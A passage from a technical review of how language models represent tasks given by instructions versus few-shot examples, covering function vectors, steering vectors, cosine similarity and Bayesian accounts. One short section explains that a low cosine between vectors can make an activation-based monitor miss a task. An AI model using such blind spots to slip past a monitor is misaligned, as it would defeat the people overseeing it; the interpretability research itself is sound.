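$$\alpha=\frac{P}{D^*}.$$

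With five categories, a transition at 20 dimensions gives a capacity of 0.25, and one at 10 dimensions gives 0.5. A higher capacity means the categories are easier to tell apart.

Examples made the categories easier to separate at the tokens of the test sentence in the early and middle layers, while the instruction had little effect there. But at the last token, where the model prepares its answer, the instruction raised capacity, starting around layer 8 of 32 in the Llama model. Examples raised it further.

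Kirsanov and colleagues conclude that instructions and examples work through distinct representational mechanisms. Two of their results suggest that much of the difference in how the model represents the test sentence has little to do with knowledge of the task. Examples affected the sentence tokens in nearly the same way whether their labels were correct, replaced with letters or consistently swapped. Examples for one task, such as sorting by topic, also made sentences easier to separate by sentiment, though less than sentiment examples did. Reading similar sentences evidently helps the model process the next one, and an instruction contains none.

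With five or fewer examples, the model's categories were already easier to separate at the last token than with the instruction, but its answers were less accurate. Across different sets of five examples, accuracy ranged from below 10 per cent to about 60 per cent, while capacity hardly changed. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute the failures to the model's output step, which did not use the available separation.

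Capacity and cosine similarity can also lead to different conclusions. Adding the same task vector to every sentence's state would leave the distances between those states unchanged. Two prompts could therefore add similar task vectors and still produce different distances between the states, for instance because one prompt supplied more context.

### What a low cosine can and cannot show

A low cosine can make a monitor miss a task. Suppose the monitor looks for the task by measuring how far the model's activity extends along a direction found with examples. If the vector from an instruction has a cosine of 0.1 with that direction, the monitor measures only a tenth of the vector's length.

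The two vectors may still have something in common even if their cosine similarity is low. *Causality ≠ Invariance* argues that if function vectors contained a shared, linearly readable concept, cosine similarity should reveal it, but the vectors $(10,0,1)$ and $(0,10,1)$ are a counterexample. Their cosine is about 0.01 because the large entries reflect two different layouts, yet their third entries are identical. A later component that reads only the third entry receives the same signal from both. Cosine gives the most weight to the largest differences, whether or not they affect the model's next step.

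Two vectors at right angles can even have the same effect, as in the toy model whose later layers respond to either of two numbers. A component that reads the residual stream through a weight matrix $W$ gets the same result from vectors $u$ and $v$ if $W(u-v)=0$. For example, when a head in Llama-3.1-8B reduces 4,096 numbers to 128, vectors can differ along at least 3,968 dimensions without changing the result. The model rescales the residual stream before each reading, which complicates the calculation, but different vectors can still give the same result.

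Vectors with low cosine similarity can still have similar effects. In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from multiple-choice and open-ended prompts are nearly at right angles. But inserting one attention head's activity from multiple-choice prompts into open-ended English prompts that no longer showed the task raised the probability of the correct answer by up to 23 percentage points. Inserting open-ended activity into multiple-choice prompts raised it by at most 2 points, so the two kinds of activity are not fully interchangeable in their effect on later layers.

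Braun and colleagues found seven types of prompt about equally effective for producing steering vectors, including types with instructions and types with five examples. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) used 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality and found cosines from 0.07 to 0.86 between vectors from different prompt types. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type also tended to be easy to steer with the others. Nadaf cites a more extreme case, in which Goldman-Wetzler and Turner found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all produced the same behaviour.

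A preliminary study of three tasks found a correlation of −0.57 between the cosine of two vectors and how well one worked on the other's wording, which suggested that more similar vectors transferred worse. Nadaf overturned this result with 12 tasks and six models, finding correlations between −0.20 and +0.13. Two of the three original tasks had hardly worked, so the first result mostly reflected differences between tasks.

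## Replacing one vector with the other, and adding the two

If a demonstration function vector and an instruction function vector carried the same information, either could replace the other, and adding both would help no more than strengthening one. The results on replacement are mixed. Each kind of function vector does worse in the other's test, but lexical task heads raise accuracy to a similar degree whichever prompt type supplies their activity. Adding the two vectors tests whether they duplicate each other, which they may do even if each works alone.

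### Adding both function vectors

Davidson and colleagues added both vectors to the residual stream at the same layer, a third of the way up the model. With $h$ for the state at the last token, the altered state is

$$h' = h + v^D + v^I.$$

Adding the two vectors worked better than using either alone in three of the four Llama models that Davidson and colleagues concentrated on. The exception was the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where the instruction function vector (FV) does poorly at the depth used. The researchers were surprised that the two vectors did not interfere with each other, since each had been extracted independently. They take the gain as evidence that the vectors carry different information, and as support for the common practice of putting both an instruction and examples in a prompt.

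They also tried inserting the two vectors at different layers, between a quarter and half of the way up the model. In the same three models, inserting both at the same layer still worked best. In base Llama-3.1-8B, the best combination was the demonstration FV after layer 10 and the instruction FV after layer 8. The instruction FV alone worked best after layer 15, so the best depth for one vector can change considerably when another is present.

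### Adding the same vector twice

The sum of two vectors is usually longer than either one, so it changes the model's activity more. To find out how much of the gain comes from this larger change, Davidson and colleagues added the same FV twice. In some models and tests, this did about as well as adding the two different FVs, or better. They conclude that part of the gain comes from amplification and leave measuring that part to future work.

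Doubling a vector compared less favourably with adding the two in the mismatched tests, where the demonstration FV is applied to bare queries and the instruction FV to shuffled lists. But these tests favour the sum, because it includes the vector that suits the test, while the doubled vector comes from the other setting. On shuffled lists, for example, the sum could beat a doubled instruction FV just because it includes a demonstration FV. It would be fairer to compare the sum with a doubled demonstration FV there. That is a matched test, and in the matched tests doubling sometimes did as well as the sum.

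Doubling also did less well against the sum when Davidson and colleagues used the best layers for each intervention. This is better evidence for the sum. The sum had more options in the search, because two different vectors can be placed on nine layers in 81 ways and the same vector twice in only 45. But in three of the four models the best choice was to add both vectors at one layer, an option the doubled vector also had.

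Nor does doubling match the strength of the sum. If both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is $c$, then

$$\lVert v^D+v^I\rVert=\sqrt{2+2c}.$$

The sum has a length of 1.41 when $c=0$ and 1.73 when $c=0.5$, whereas a doubled vector always has a length of 2. The extra length could help the doubled vector, or it could disrupt the model. A norm-matched test would remove this uncertainty by scaling all three candidates to a common length $s$,

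$$s\,\frac{v^D}{\lVert v^D\rVert},\qquad s\,\frac{v^I}{\lVert v^I\rVert},\qquad s\,\frac{v^D+v^I}{\lVert v^D+v^I\rVert},$$

and comparing them at several values of $s$. If the third did better than the other two even at their best lengths, strength could not be the reason.

Such a result would not settle whether the vectors carry different information about the task, because adding two imperfect copies of the same vector also helps. Suppose the ideal task vector $t$ has length 1, and each extracted vector is $t$ plus an error of length 1, with both errors at right angles to $t$ and to each other. Each extracted vector then has a cosine of 0.71 with $t$, but their sum has a cosine of 0.82, because the two copies of $t$ add up to a length of 2 and the two errors to only 1.41. So adding the vectors could help even if both methods imperfectly recover the same task representation.

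The sum also includes the outputs of more heads, with 33 in the 3B models and 36 in the 8B models (counting heads on both lists once), compared with 20 for a doubled vector. Testing a demonstration FV built from the top 36 heads would show whether including more heads is enough to produce the gain.

### Averaging the vectors in a vision-language model

Averaging the two vectors avoids the added strength that comes from summing them. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Task Vectors Are Cross-Modal*, tested an average in Idefics2, an 8B model that accepts both images and text. They extracted task vectors from text and applied them to image inputs. In the country-capital task, for instance, the model saw a country's flag and had to name the capital.

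To get the instruction vector, Luo and colleagues gave the model a phrase such as "The capital city of the country:" and saved the hidden state at the final colon after a middle layer. For the example vector in these tests, they averaged the corresponding state over many prompts with five text examples each. They then used one of these vectors to overwrite the state at the colon where the model answers a question about an image. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

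| Task | Instruction vector | Example vector |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 58 | 61 |
| Country to currency | 22 | 40 |
| Animal to Latin name | 34 | 48 |
| Animal to name of its young | 44 | 62 |
| Food to colour | 48 | 53 |
| Food to flavour | 29 | 39 |
| Average | 39 | 51 |

Without any task information, the model was right 1 per cent of the time. Instructions can therefore supply a usable vector even for images, though examples did better on all six tasks. Luo and colleagues chose the layer using vectors from examples, which may have disadvantaged the instruction vector.

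A second experiment varied the number of examples from 5 to 30 and ignored capitalization in scoring, because an instruction alone can hardly convey it. The instruction vector, made without examples, now did as well as a vector made from five examples. The average of the two vectors improved on the five-example vector by 18 per cent. This probably means 18 percentage points, since the paper elsewhere describes a rise from 18 to 51 per cent as an improvement of 33 per cent.

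The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2025 as *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, and its code shows how the average works. Each group of five examples forms one prompt, so "30 examples" means the average of six vectors from five-example prompts. The code then computes

$$z=\tfrac12\big(\bar z_{\text{examples}}+z_{\text{instruction}}\big),$$

which gives the instruction half the weight however many examples there are.

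The average of two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ has a length of $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$, which is never more than 1. Example vectors for different tasks in Idefics2 have an average cosine of 0.58. If the instruction and example vectors for one task were no more similar than that, their average would be 11 per cent shorter than either. The gain from averaging therefore can't come from doubling the strength, as the gain from Davidson and colleagues' sum might. Luo and colleagues also overwrote the model's own state, while Davidson and colleagues added to it.

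Averaging can still help by cancelling errors. A vector from a single prompt reflects the particular five examples in it, and averaging it with almost any other estimate of the task would dilute their influence. The right control is the average of two vectors from examples, which the ten-example condition provides. Luo and colleagues report that the instruction makes a small number of examples more effective and reduces the variation between samples. They report the 18 per cent figure for the case with little data, where cancelling errors would also help most.

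### Do examples supply the output format?

Luo and colleagues suggest that the average also works because the instruction gives a general definition of the task, while the examples show the expected form of the output. Capitalization can't be responsible, because their scoring ignored it, and neither can the form of later words, because they scored only the first token the model generated. But the form of the first word can still matter. If the instruction vector makes the model begin with "The capital is", the answer counts as wrong even if the right city follows, whereas examples show that the city comes first.

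The words that the logit lens finds in the vectors offer some support for this. For the food-colour task, it finds "colors", "color" and "colour" in the instruction vector, and "yellow", "pink", "green", "purple" and "orange" in the example vector. For young animals, the top word is "baby" after the instruction and "pup" after examples. In these two tasks, the words from the instruction vector name the category, while those from the example vector include possible answers. This difference doesn't appear in every task. For the flavour task, both vectors give mostly words such as "taste" and "flavor".

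Davidson and colleagues' tests provide little evidence on whether examples mainly supply the format. If they do, adding a demonstration FV to an instruction FV should help most on the six classification tasks that the tests left out.

### Task recognition and task learning

The format explanation resembles a distinction that Pan and colleagues drew in 2023 between two parts of learning from examples. Task recognition means working out the possible answers, such as "positive" and "negative" for film reviews. Task learning means working out from the examples which of those answers is right for a given input. A model that has only recognized the task will answer with one of the two labels, but not reliably the right one.

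Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for attention heads that do each part. They used the rows of the model's output matrix, which hold one vector $w$ for each word in the vocabulary. The more a head's output $a$ points along $w_{\text{positive}}$, the more it raises the score of "positive". The vectors for all the candidate labels span a small subspace, and a head's task recognition score is the length of its output within that subspace:

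$$\text{TR}(a)=\lVert \mathrm{Proj}_{\text{labels}}\,a\rVert .$$

The task learning score measures how much the head favours the correct label $y$ over the wrong labels $y'$, relative to the first score:

$$\text{TL}(a)=\frac{\mathrm{mean}_{y'\neq y}\; a\cdot(w_y-w_{y'})}{\text{TR}(a)}.$$

Suppose the residual stream has three numbers, with $w_{\text{positive}}=(1,0,0)$ and $w_{\text{negative}}=(0,1,0)$, and the correct answer is "positive". A head that writes $(2,2,1)$ raises both labels equally, so it has a TR score of 2.83 and a TL score of 0. A head that writes $(2,0,1)$ has a TR score of 2 and a TL score of 1. A weakness of the TR score is that a head that writes $(-2,-2,1)$ also gets 2.83, although it lowers both labels.

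In Llama 3 8B, the heads with the highest task recognition scores overlapped strongly with induction heads, which find earlier occurrences of the current token and copy the token that followed. At the colon before the final answer, an induction head attends to the labels that followed earlier colons. On average, the top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked at about the top 20 per cent for task recognition but only the top 50 per cent for task learning, the level expected from a random ranking. Task learning heads paid more attention to the query.

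These experiments all used prompts with examples, but they suggest why an instruction might produce weaker task recognition. An induction head can copy the candidate answers from examples, but it can copy them from an instruction only if the instruction lists them.

### Reweighting the parts of a task vector

In *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026) applied the same distinction to task vectors from both instructions and examples. They used classification tasks, including judging sentiment and sorting news by topic, two tasks of the kind that Davidson and colleagues had left out. For each of 256 queries, they took the hidden state at the last token with the task in the prompt and subtracted the state with only the query. They averaged these differences to get each task vector.

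They then used the output matrix to define two directions for a task with $K$ labels:

$$d_{\text{TR}}=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k,\qquad d_{\text{TL}}(y)=w_y-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k\neq y}w_k .$$

The first raises all the candidate labels, and the second raises one label relative to the others. Projecting the task vector onto these directions gives a task recognition part and a task learning part, and everything else is the residual $v_\perp$. Below the last layer, the projection gives more weight to differences that would change the probabilities of the labels. Horiba and colleagues then varied the strength of the first two parts:

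$$u(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\,v_{\text{TR}}+\beta\,v_{\text{TL}}+v_\perp .$$

Setting $\alpha=\beta=1$ gives the original vector. Every version was scaled to the length of the hidden state it was added to, so a gain cannot come from greater length. The comparison between the sum and the doubled function vector lacks this length matching.

Horiba and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ and $\beta$ on labelled data. At each layer, they tried 42 settings between 0 and 2 using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier results to choose the next setting. They then tested the most accurate layer and setting on 500 new examples. The table gives the accuracy on those examples, in per cent, before and after tuning. SUBJ asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, and Financial PhraseBank asks for the sentiment of financial statements.

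| Model and task | Instruction: original | Instruction: tuned | Examples: original | Examples: tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, SST-2 (film reviews) | 11.2 | 79.6 | 80.4 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, SUBJ | 48.8 | 67.8 | 48.8 | 67.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Financial PhraseBank | 13.0 | 56.8 | 60.4 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, AG News (topics) | 0.0 | 50.6 | 59.0 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SST-2 | 0.4 | 84.2 | 69.8 | 85.0 |
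| Llama-3.1-8B, SUBJ | 55.2 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Financial PhraseBank | 45.2 | 63.0 | 61.0 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AG News | 14.8 | 65.8 | 57.6 | 67.6 |

Tuning raised the accuracy of instruction vectors by 43 points on average and that of example vectors by 8. In the 8B model, the accuracies of the two kinds of tuned vector were within three points of each other on every task. In the 1B model, the example vector's gain of 2.4 points on SST-2 is small, given that each accuracy, measured on 500 examples, has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

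The original instruction vectors are probably more accurate than the table shows. Horiba and colleagues chose each layer to maximize the tuned vector's accuracy, then tested the original vector at the same layer, where it may do much worse than at its own best layer.

For their random-direction controls, they instead used the layer where the original vector did best. They split the same vector along two random directions, either unconstrained or at right angles to the task recognition and task learning parts, and ran the same search. The random directions sometimes raised accuracy too, but the label-based directions gave clearly larger gains for instruction vectors. With example vectors, the difference was smaller.

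These controls are weaker than they look. The search always includes the original vector, so its result cannot be worse than the original on the tuning data, whatever directions it uses. Also, in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the parts of a vector that lie along two random directions typically make up about 2 per cent of its length, so doubling or removing them barely changes the vector. A stronger control would use random parts as large as the two label-based parts.

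### How far reweighting supports the format explanation

The original instruction vectors gave accuracies of 11.2 and 0.4 per cent on SST-2. Guessing between the two labels would be right about half the time, so most of the answers must have been some other word. In the 1B model, the best settings for instruction vectors on SST-2 and SUBJ combined a relatively large task recognition part with a small task learning part. Pushing the model towards both labels therefore helped more than strengthening its preference for one of them, as the format explanation predicts.

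The settings also suggest that the instruction vector already contained some information about the format. The search could at most double the existing task recognition part, so the original vector must have pushed the model towards the labels, but too weakly relative to the rest of the vector. Horiba and colleagues' example of an instruction asks the model to classify a query as positive or negative, which names both labels. If the instructions they used in the experiments did the same, the prompt contained the format and the extracted vector under-represented it.

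In both models, the tuned SST-2 instruction vector worked best at the last layer. Only the output step follows that layer, so adding a fixed vector there cannot start any further processing of the review. It only shifts the word scores, in the same direction for every review. The model's state for the bare query must therefore already contain information about whether the review is favourable, and the vector only has to raise both labels above other words. For the same reason, the task learning part in a two-label task pushes every review towards the same label, so shrinking it may only remove a bias. The jump from 11.2 to 79.6 per cent is thus good evidence that the instruction vector makes the model answer in the right form, but weak evidence that it makes the model judge sentiment.

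Tuning also adds information that no instruction supplied. The researchers specified the label words when they built the two directions, and the labelled examples determined the weights. The tuned instruction and example vectors may reach similar accuracies partly because tuning added this information to both, so the similar accuracies don't show that the original vectors represented the task in the same way.

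When tested separately, the parts mostly behaved as intended. On SST-2 and SUBJ, adding only the task recognition part changed the model's preference for the labels over other words but barely changed its preference between the labels. The task learning part changed both. More task recognition did not always strengthen the preference for the labels. The method did not help on one harder task, recognizing implied commitments and refusals in Japanese financial responses. Tuning improved accuracy in the later layers of the 1B model but had little or no effect in the 8B model.

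These tasks all have a short list of labels, whereas Luo and colleagues' tasks have open-ended answers such as capitals and Latin names. Horiba and colleagues also tuned each vector separately and never combined the two kinds. One could test the format explanation directly by adding only the task recognition part of an example vector to an instruction vector, at matched length, and comparing the result with adding only the remainder. If examples mainly contribute the output format, the task recognition part should produce most of the gain.

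## Instructions and examples as evidence about one hidden task

One theoretical reason to expect instructions and examples to converge inside a model is that both are evidence about which task the writer had in mind. Inferring that task helps a model predict how the prompt continues, so a model that uses evidence well should combine the instruction "Name the capital" with the example pair Australia and Canberra. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021 that learning from examples is Bayesian inference about a hidden task. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) adds the instruction to this account as a separate piece of evidence.

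### Bayes' rule for a prompt

Suppose only two tasks are possible: $A$, naming a country's capital, and $B$, naming its largest city. The prompt contains an instruction $i$ and examples $D$, which pair inputs $x_n$ with outputs $y_n$. If the instruction and the examples each depend only on the task, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid i,D)}{P(B\mid i,D)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\log\frac{P(i\mid A)}{P(i\mid B)}+\sum_{n}\log\frac{P(y_n\mid x_n,A)}{P(y_n\mid x_n,B)}.$$

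The left side is the log-odds of the two tasks. The right side has a term for how common each task is, a term for the instruction and a term for each example.

Suppose the two tasks are equally common, and writers of examples give the city that fits their task 99 per cent of the time and the other city 1 per cent. Suppose also that they write "Name the capital" 20 times as often for task $A$ as for task $B$.

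| Part of the prompt | Likelihood under "capital" relative to "largest city" | Added to the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| "Name the capital" | 20 | +3.0 |
| France, Paris | 1 | 0 |
| Australia, Canberra | 99 | +4.6 |
| Australia, Sydney | 1/99 | −4.6 |

Paris is both the capital and the largest city, so examples like it leave the odds even, however many there are. Canberra alone raises the probability of the capital task to 99 per cent, and adding the instruction brings the log-odds to 7.6, or 1,980 to 1. If Sydney replaces Canberra, the log-odds fall to −1.6 and the probability of the capital task to 17 per cent, even with the instruction. Adding Turkey with Istanbul reduces the probability to 0.2 per cent. Examples can therefore outweigh an instruction, but only if they distinguish between the tasks.

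Tong and colleagues use the same pair of rules as an illustration and also tested the idea on Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba. The model had to name the sport associated with a country. When several rules could explain the examples, accuracy fell from 27 per cent after two examples to 20 per cent after eight. When the examples pointed to one rule, accuracy rose from 42 to 60 per cent. The two sets used different pairs of countries and sports, so they may also have differed in other ways.

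The formula also shows why accuracy is a poor measure of how evidence combines. The instruction's +3.0 raises a probability of 50 per cent to 95, but a probability of 99 per cent only to 99.95. As the theory predicts, adding both function vectors improves accuracy, but that improvement can't show whether their contributions add up in log-odds.

### Examples and steering as shifts in belief

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether effects add in log-odds, using steering vectors in place of instructions. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would make various statements, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The prompt included up to 128 earlier exchanges whose answers fitted a persona, such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. They also added a steering vector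 for the persona, built from the difference in the model's average activity between two contrasting sets of prompts.

With $N$ for the number of examples and $m$ for the strength of the steering vector, their model of the log-odds of the persona is

$$\log o = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The constant $b$ is the starting point, and the researchers fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ to the model's behaviour. Because the exponent is below 1, later examples count for less than earlier ones, whereas equally informative examples count equally in Bayes' rule. Setting the log-odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

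$$N^*(m)=\left[-\frac{a\,m+b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

With invented values of $b=-6$, $\gamma=1$ and $\alpha=0.5$, the persona takes over after 36 examples. Steering that contributes $a\,m=2$ reduces this to 16.

Across five personas, the formula's predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting had an average correlation of 0.98 with the observed behaviour. Its predicted crossover points had a correlation of 0.97 with the real ones. The formula predicted average behaviour, which Bigelow and colleagues found easier to fit than individual responses. The relationship also no longer held when steering was too strong.

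They interpret steering as a change in the prior because it adds the same amount whatever the input. A single instruction would also add the same amount each time, so behaviour alone could not show whether a model treats the instruction as a prior or as evidence. They did not vary an instruction, and they considered only two alternatives at a time, the persona and its absence.

These results leave open how the network carries out the inference. Steering usually worked in only one layer or a few. Vectors extracted from prompts with several examples also steered the model less than vectors extracted from a single question, even after the researchers made their lengths equal. This is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that more examples only push the model's state further along one direction, since vectors of equal length should then have worked equally well.

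### How examples add up in a function vector

Bayes' rule has one term for each example, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, found a similar sum inside models. They extracted a separate function vector $v_i$ for each example by preventing the last token from attending to the other examples. They then approximated the vector of the whole prompt as

$$v\approx\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i v_i.$$

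The researchers fitted the weights $w_i$ to a whole batch of prompts, not to each prompt separately. In Gemma 2 2B, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector and accounted for at least 87.5 per cent of its variation. Inserting the sum into bare queries recovered most of the full vector's effect on accuracy. The study covered ten tasks and six Gemma and Llama models with up to 27 billion parameters.

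Much of the fit comes from what all prompts for a task have in common. When Wang and colleagues combined example vectors from different prompts for the same task, the cosine was still often between 0.80 and 0.85, so the particular examples in a prompt explain only the improvement beyond that.

Half of the tasks included ambiguous examples, similar to the pair France and Paris. In a past-tense task, "let" paired with "let" fits both putting the verb in the past tense and copying it, while "make" paired with "made" rules out copying. Some prompts had three clear examples out of ten. When the researchers kept the examples in these prompts from exchanging information, the clear ones received 32 per cent of the attention that function-vector heads gave to examples, close to an equal share of 30 per cent. When later examples could draw on earlier ones, the figure rose to 61 per cent.

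A theorem in the same paper, about a simplified one-layer transformer that has to tell two tasks apart, gives a reason for this pattern. In the best solution that performs above chance, every clear example contributes a vector that depends only on the task, and ambiguous examples get less attention whenever clear ones are present. Giving little weight to an uninformative example agrees with Bayes' rule, where its term is zero.

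An example's weight depends on the other examples, so the addition is less straightforward than it appears from the formula. In five-example prompts for the ambiguous past-tense task, the last example was ambiguous, and its share of the total weight was 0.35 when the examples were isolated from one another and −0.01 when they could interact. For a capitalization task, the last example was also ambiguous, and its share fell from 0.22 to −0.09 when the examples could interact, so the best approximation subtracted some of its vector. These weights are hard to interpret as contributions of single examples. When the examples can interact, each $v_i$ may already contain information from earlier examples, and weight can shift between similar vectors with little effect on the fit.

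The fit was also looser in a small test with 20 examples. For country-capital prompts in Gemma 2 9B, the sum accounted for only 69 per cent of the variation in the full vector, although inserting the sum worked at least as well as inserting the full vector.

The attention head in the simplified transformer also averages the examples instead of adding up their evidence, because its attention weights sum to 1. Ten clear examples therefore produce the same vector as one, whereas Bayes' rule makes the log-odds ten times as high. A real head can produce a larger output by moving attention from other tokens to the examples, and Yang and colleagues found that the outputs of lexical task heads grow as examples accumulate. Neither point establishes that the growth follows Bayes' rule.

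None of these prompts contained an instruction, but Wang and colleagues suggest that a similar sum could help explain why instructions and examples complement each other. They do not rule out more complicated interactions elsewhere in the model.

### Small models trained on both kinds of evidence

Nobody can calculate the correct odds for an existing model, because the full set of tasks in its training text is unknown. Tong and colleagues avoided this problem by training two-layer transformers on three tasks they defined themselves: addition, subtraction and multiplication, each modulo 17 (keeping only the remainder after division by 17).

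One experiment concerned repeated instructions. Eight copies of one instruction provide no more evidence than the original, while eight independently chosen instructions provide eight pieces of evidence. The models saw $N$ instructions, of which $K$ were distinct. Each instruction was a list of four numbers that was 3.7 times as likely under its own task as under either of the other two. Every example was $(0,0)\to0$, which fits all three tasks, so only the instructions could identify the task.

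The researchers changed the instructions from ones that favoured addition to ones that favoured subtraction and measured the shift $C$ in the log-odds of the two answers. They then fitted

$$C=a+b_N N+b_K K.$$

The table gives the coefficients for three kinds of training data, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

| Instructions in each training prompt | Per position, $b_N$ | Per distinct instruction, $b_K$ |
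|---|---|---|
| Copies of one | −0.0002 (−0.0008 to 0.0004) | 0.00003 (0.00000 to 0.00006) |
| A varying number of distinct ones, each copied | 0.0012 (−0.0011 to 0.0035) | 0.0003 (0.0002 to 0.0004) |
| Independent choices at every position | −0.0017 (−0.0070 to 0.0038) | 0.0012 (0.0010 to 0.0015) |

Tong and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn to count distinct instructions instead of copies. The direction of the effect supports this conclusion, but the effect is much smaller than Bayes' rule implies. Each additional distinct instruction should shift the log-odds by 2.6, about 8,000 times the effect in the middle row. The straight-line fit could hide a larger response that levels off after the first few instructions. The data also don't show that copies have less effect than distinct instructions, because the confidence interval for $b_N$ in the middle row extends to more than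 ten times the estimate for $b_K$.

Another experiment used informative examples, each shifting the log-odds by 5.4 on average. After four of them, an exact Bayesian calculation gives the wrong tasks a probability of 0.03 per cent. The trained transformers accumulated evidence much more slowly, with an error of 18 per cent after four examples and 0.3 per cent after 64.

According to the theory, a single instruction that conflicts with the examples subtracts a fixed amount from the evidence they provide, even if it is repeated, so enough examples will outweigh it. If every example has its own, different wrong instruction, the amount subtracted can grow along with the evidence, and more examples may not help. The researchers tested this in Qwen3-235B with up to 50 addition problems that had the wrong operator sign. When every problem used a multiplication sign but gave the sum, the model became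 more confident in the correct digits as examples accumulated. When the signs varied among multiplication, division and subtraction, its confidence remained low and unstable. The test used only one fixed query, and an operator sign is a much simpler cue than a written instruction.

The guarantee that examples eventually outweigh the instruction applies to an idealized Bayesian predictor, which a trained model may not match. Tong and colleagues compared the two on instructions increasingly unlike those in training. For an instruction close to a familiar one, the largest gap between the model's and the predictor's probabilities for any answer was 0.13 with one example and 0.10 with 64. For an instruction 16 times as far from the familiar one, the gap was 0.53 with one example and 0.56 with 64, so more examples did not bring the model closer to the ideal predictor.

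They also set written instructions against examples in Qwen3-4B. They gave the model 1 to 32 examples, all showing addition, and gradually changed the instruction's vectors from "Perform addition modulo 17" to "Perform subtraction modulo 17". The log-odds of the subtraction answer changed about seven times as fast in the middle half of this path as near the addition end. This design could show whether the effects of instructions and examples add in log-odds, but the reported figures average over the number of examples.

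### Examples that change how an instruction is encoded

The sum in Bayes' rule assumes that the instruction's meaning is already known. If a company calls one of its operations "Atlas", a label Tong and colleagues use as an illustration, a model may need examples to infer what the label means. The evidence from the instruction then depends on the examples.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) observed a related change inside models. They arranged the names of fruits on a grid and gave the model a random walk of 48 to 80 steps between neighbouring fruits. The prompt then showed a few pairs, such as "lime" and "fig", in which the second fruit was two places to the right of the first. The model had to make the same move from another fruit. The few-shot prompts began with 1 to 32 solved problems of this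 kind, each with the fruits in different places. The main tests used three Qwen3 models, five types of grid and 300 test problems per grid.

In the paper, "instruction" means the set of fruit pairs. The researchers avoided the sentence "move two steps to the right" because rotating or reflecting the grid changes which direction is right. Their instruction therefore consists of input-output examples, so the study doesn't compare a verbal description with examples.

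To see whether the model's states reflected the grid, they used normalized Dirichlet energy. With $h_u$ for the state of fruit $u$, and $A_{uv}=1$ if $u$ and $v$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise, it is

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u,v}A_{uv}\lVert h_u-h_v\rVert^2}{\sum_{u,v}\lVert h_u-h_v\rVert^2}.$$

A low energy means that neighbouring fruits have similar states. If apple, fig and lime are in a row with states 0, 1 and 2, the energy is $2/6=0.33$. If fig and lime swap states, it rises to $5/6=0.83$.

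Solved problems improved accuracy in all three models on every type of grid. The energy of the fruits in the random walk hardly changed, so the model had already represented the grid without the solved problems. But in the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the energy of the fruits in the instruction fell as the number of solved problems increased, which means those words became more closely aligned with the grid.

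Solved problems in the prompt also increased the damage from removing the grid information from the random walk's states, relative to removing an equally large random part. The model evidently relied more on the grid when it had solved problems, although Matsutani and colleagues note that shortcuts such as eliminating candidate answers contributed to the higher accuracy. In the middle and later layers, attention shifted from the instruction to the random walk. Examples can thus change how a model encodes and uses other parts of the prompt, an effect that a sum of independent vectors would not capture.

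### Good pooling does not require a shared format

Bayes' rule specifies how strongly a model should favour each task, but not which heads or directions should carry the evidence. Suppose the query is Turkey, and the model should favour Ankara over Istanbul exactly as strongly as it favours the capital task. Let $d$ be the output vector for Ankara minus the one for Istanbul. Ignoring the final rescaling, the log-odds of Ankara over Istanbul are $d\cdot h$, where $h$ is the last hidden state.

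With $d=(1,1)$, the instruction "Name the capital" could add $(3.0,0)$ to the state and the example of Canberra could add $(0,4.6)$. The dot products of these vectors with $d$ sum to log-odds of 7.6, as Bayes' rule requires. The vectors $(1.5,1.5)$ and $(2.3,2.3)$ give the same total, so, as in the earlier toy model, the two vectors can be at right angles or point in the same direction. Separate pathways that meet only at the output can therefore combine evidence correctly, and the Bayesian account isn't undermined if instructions and examples use mostly different causal heads.

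Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also separate statistics from mechanism in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*. They show that if tasks differ in only a few respects, Bayesian inference needs only a few coordinates, but say this does not prove how a transformer carries out the inference. They tested the mechanism separately in Llama-3-8B by patching part of the hidden state from intact example prompts into corrupted ones. A subspace of 68 to 73 dimensions, out of 4,096, restored 78.8 per cent of the lost accuracy, and the remaining dimensions restored none. Examples therefore produce a compact task signal in this model. The prompts contained no instructions, so the experiment does not show whether instructions use the same subspace.

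To find out where a model combines the two kinds of evidence, a researcher would have to vary both in the same prompts. The researcher could combine an instruction to name capitals with different numbers of decisive examples, then measure the capital task's log-odds at the output and the strength of the demonstration function vector's direction at each layer. If the instruction changed the output but not that direction, the model would have to combine the evidence somewhere else.

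## Whether one vector holds the task, and for how long

Comparing a vector from examples with one from an instruction assumes that each prompt produces a single task vector and that this vector lasts long enough to find. If a model builds several vectors for one task, or holds the task only briefly, the two vectors may differ because they were taken at different points in the same process.

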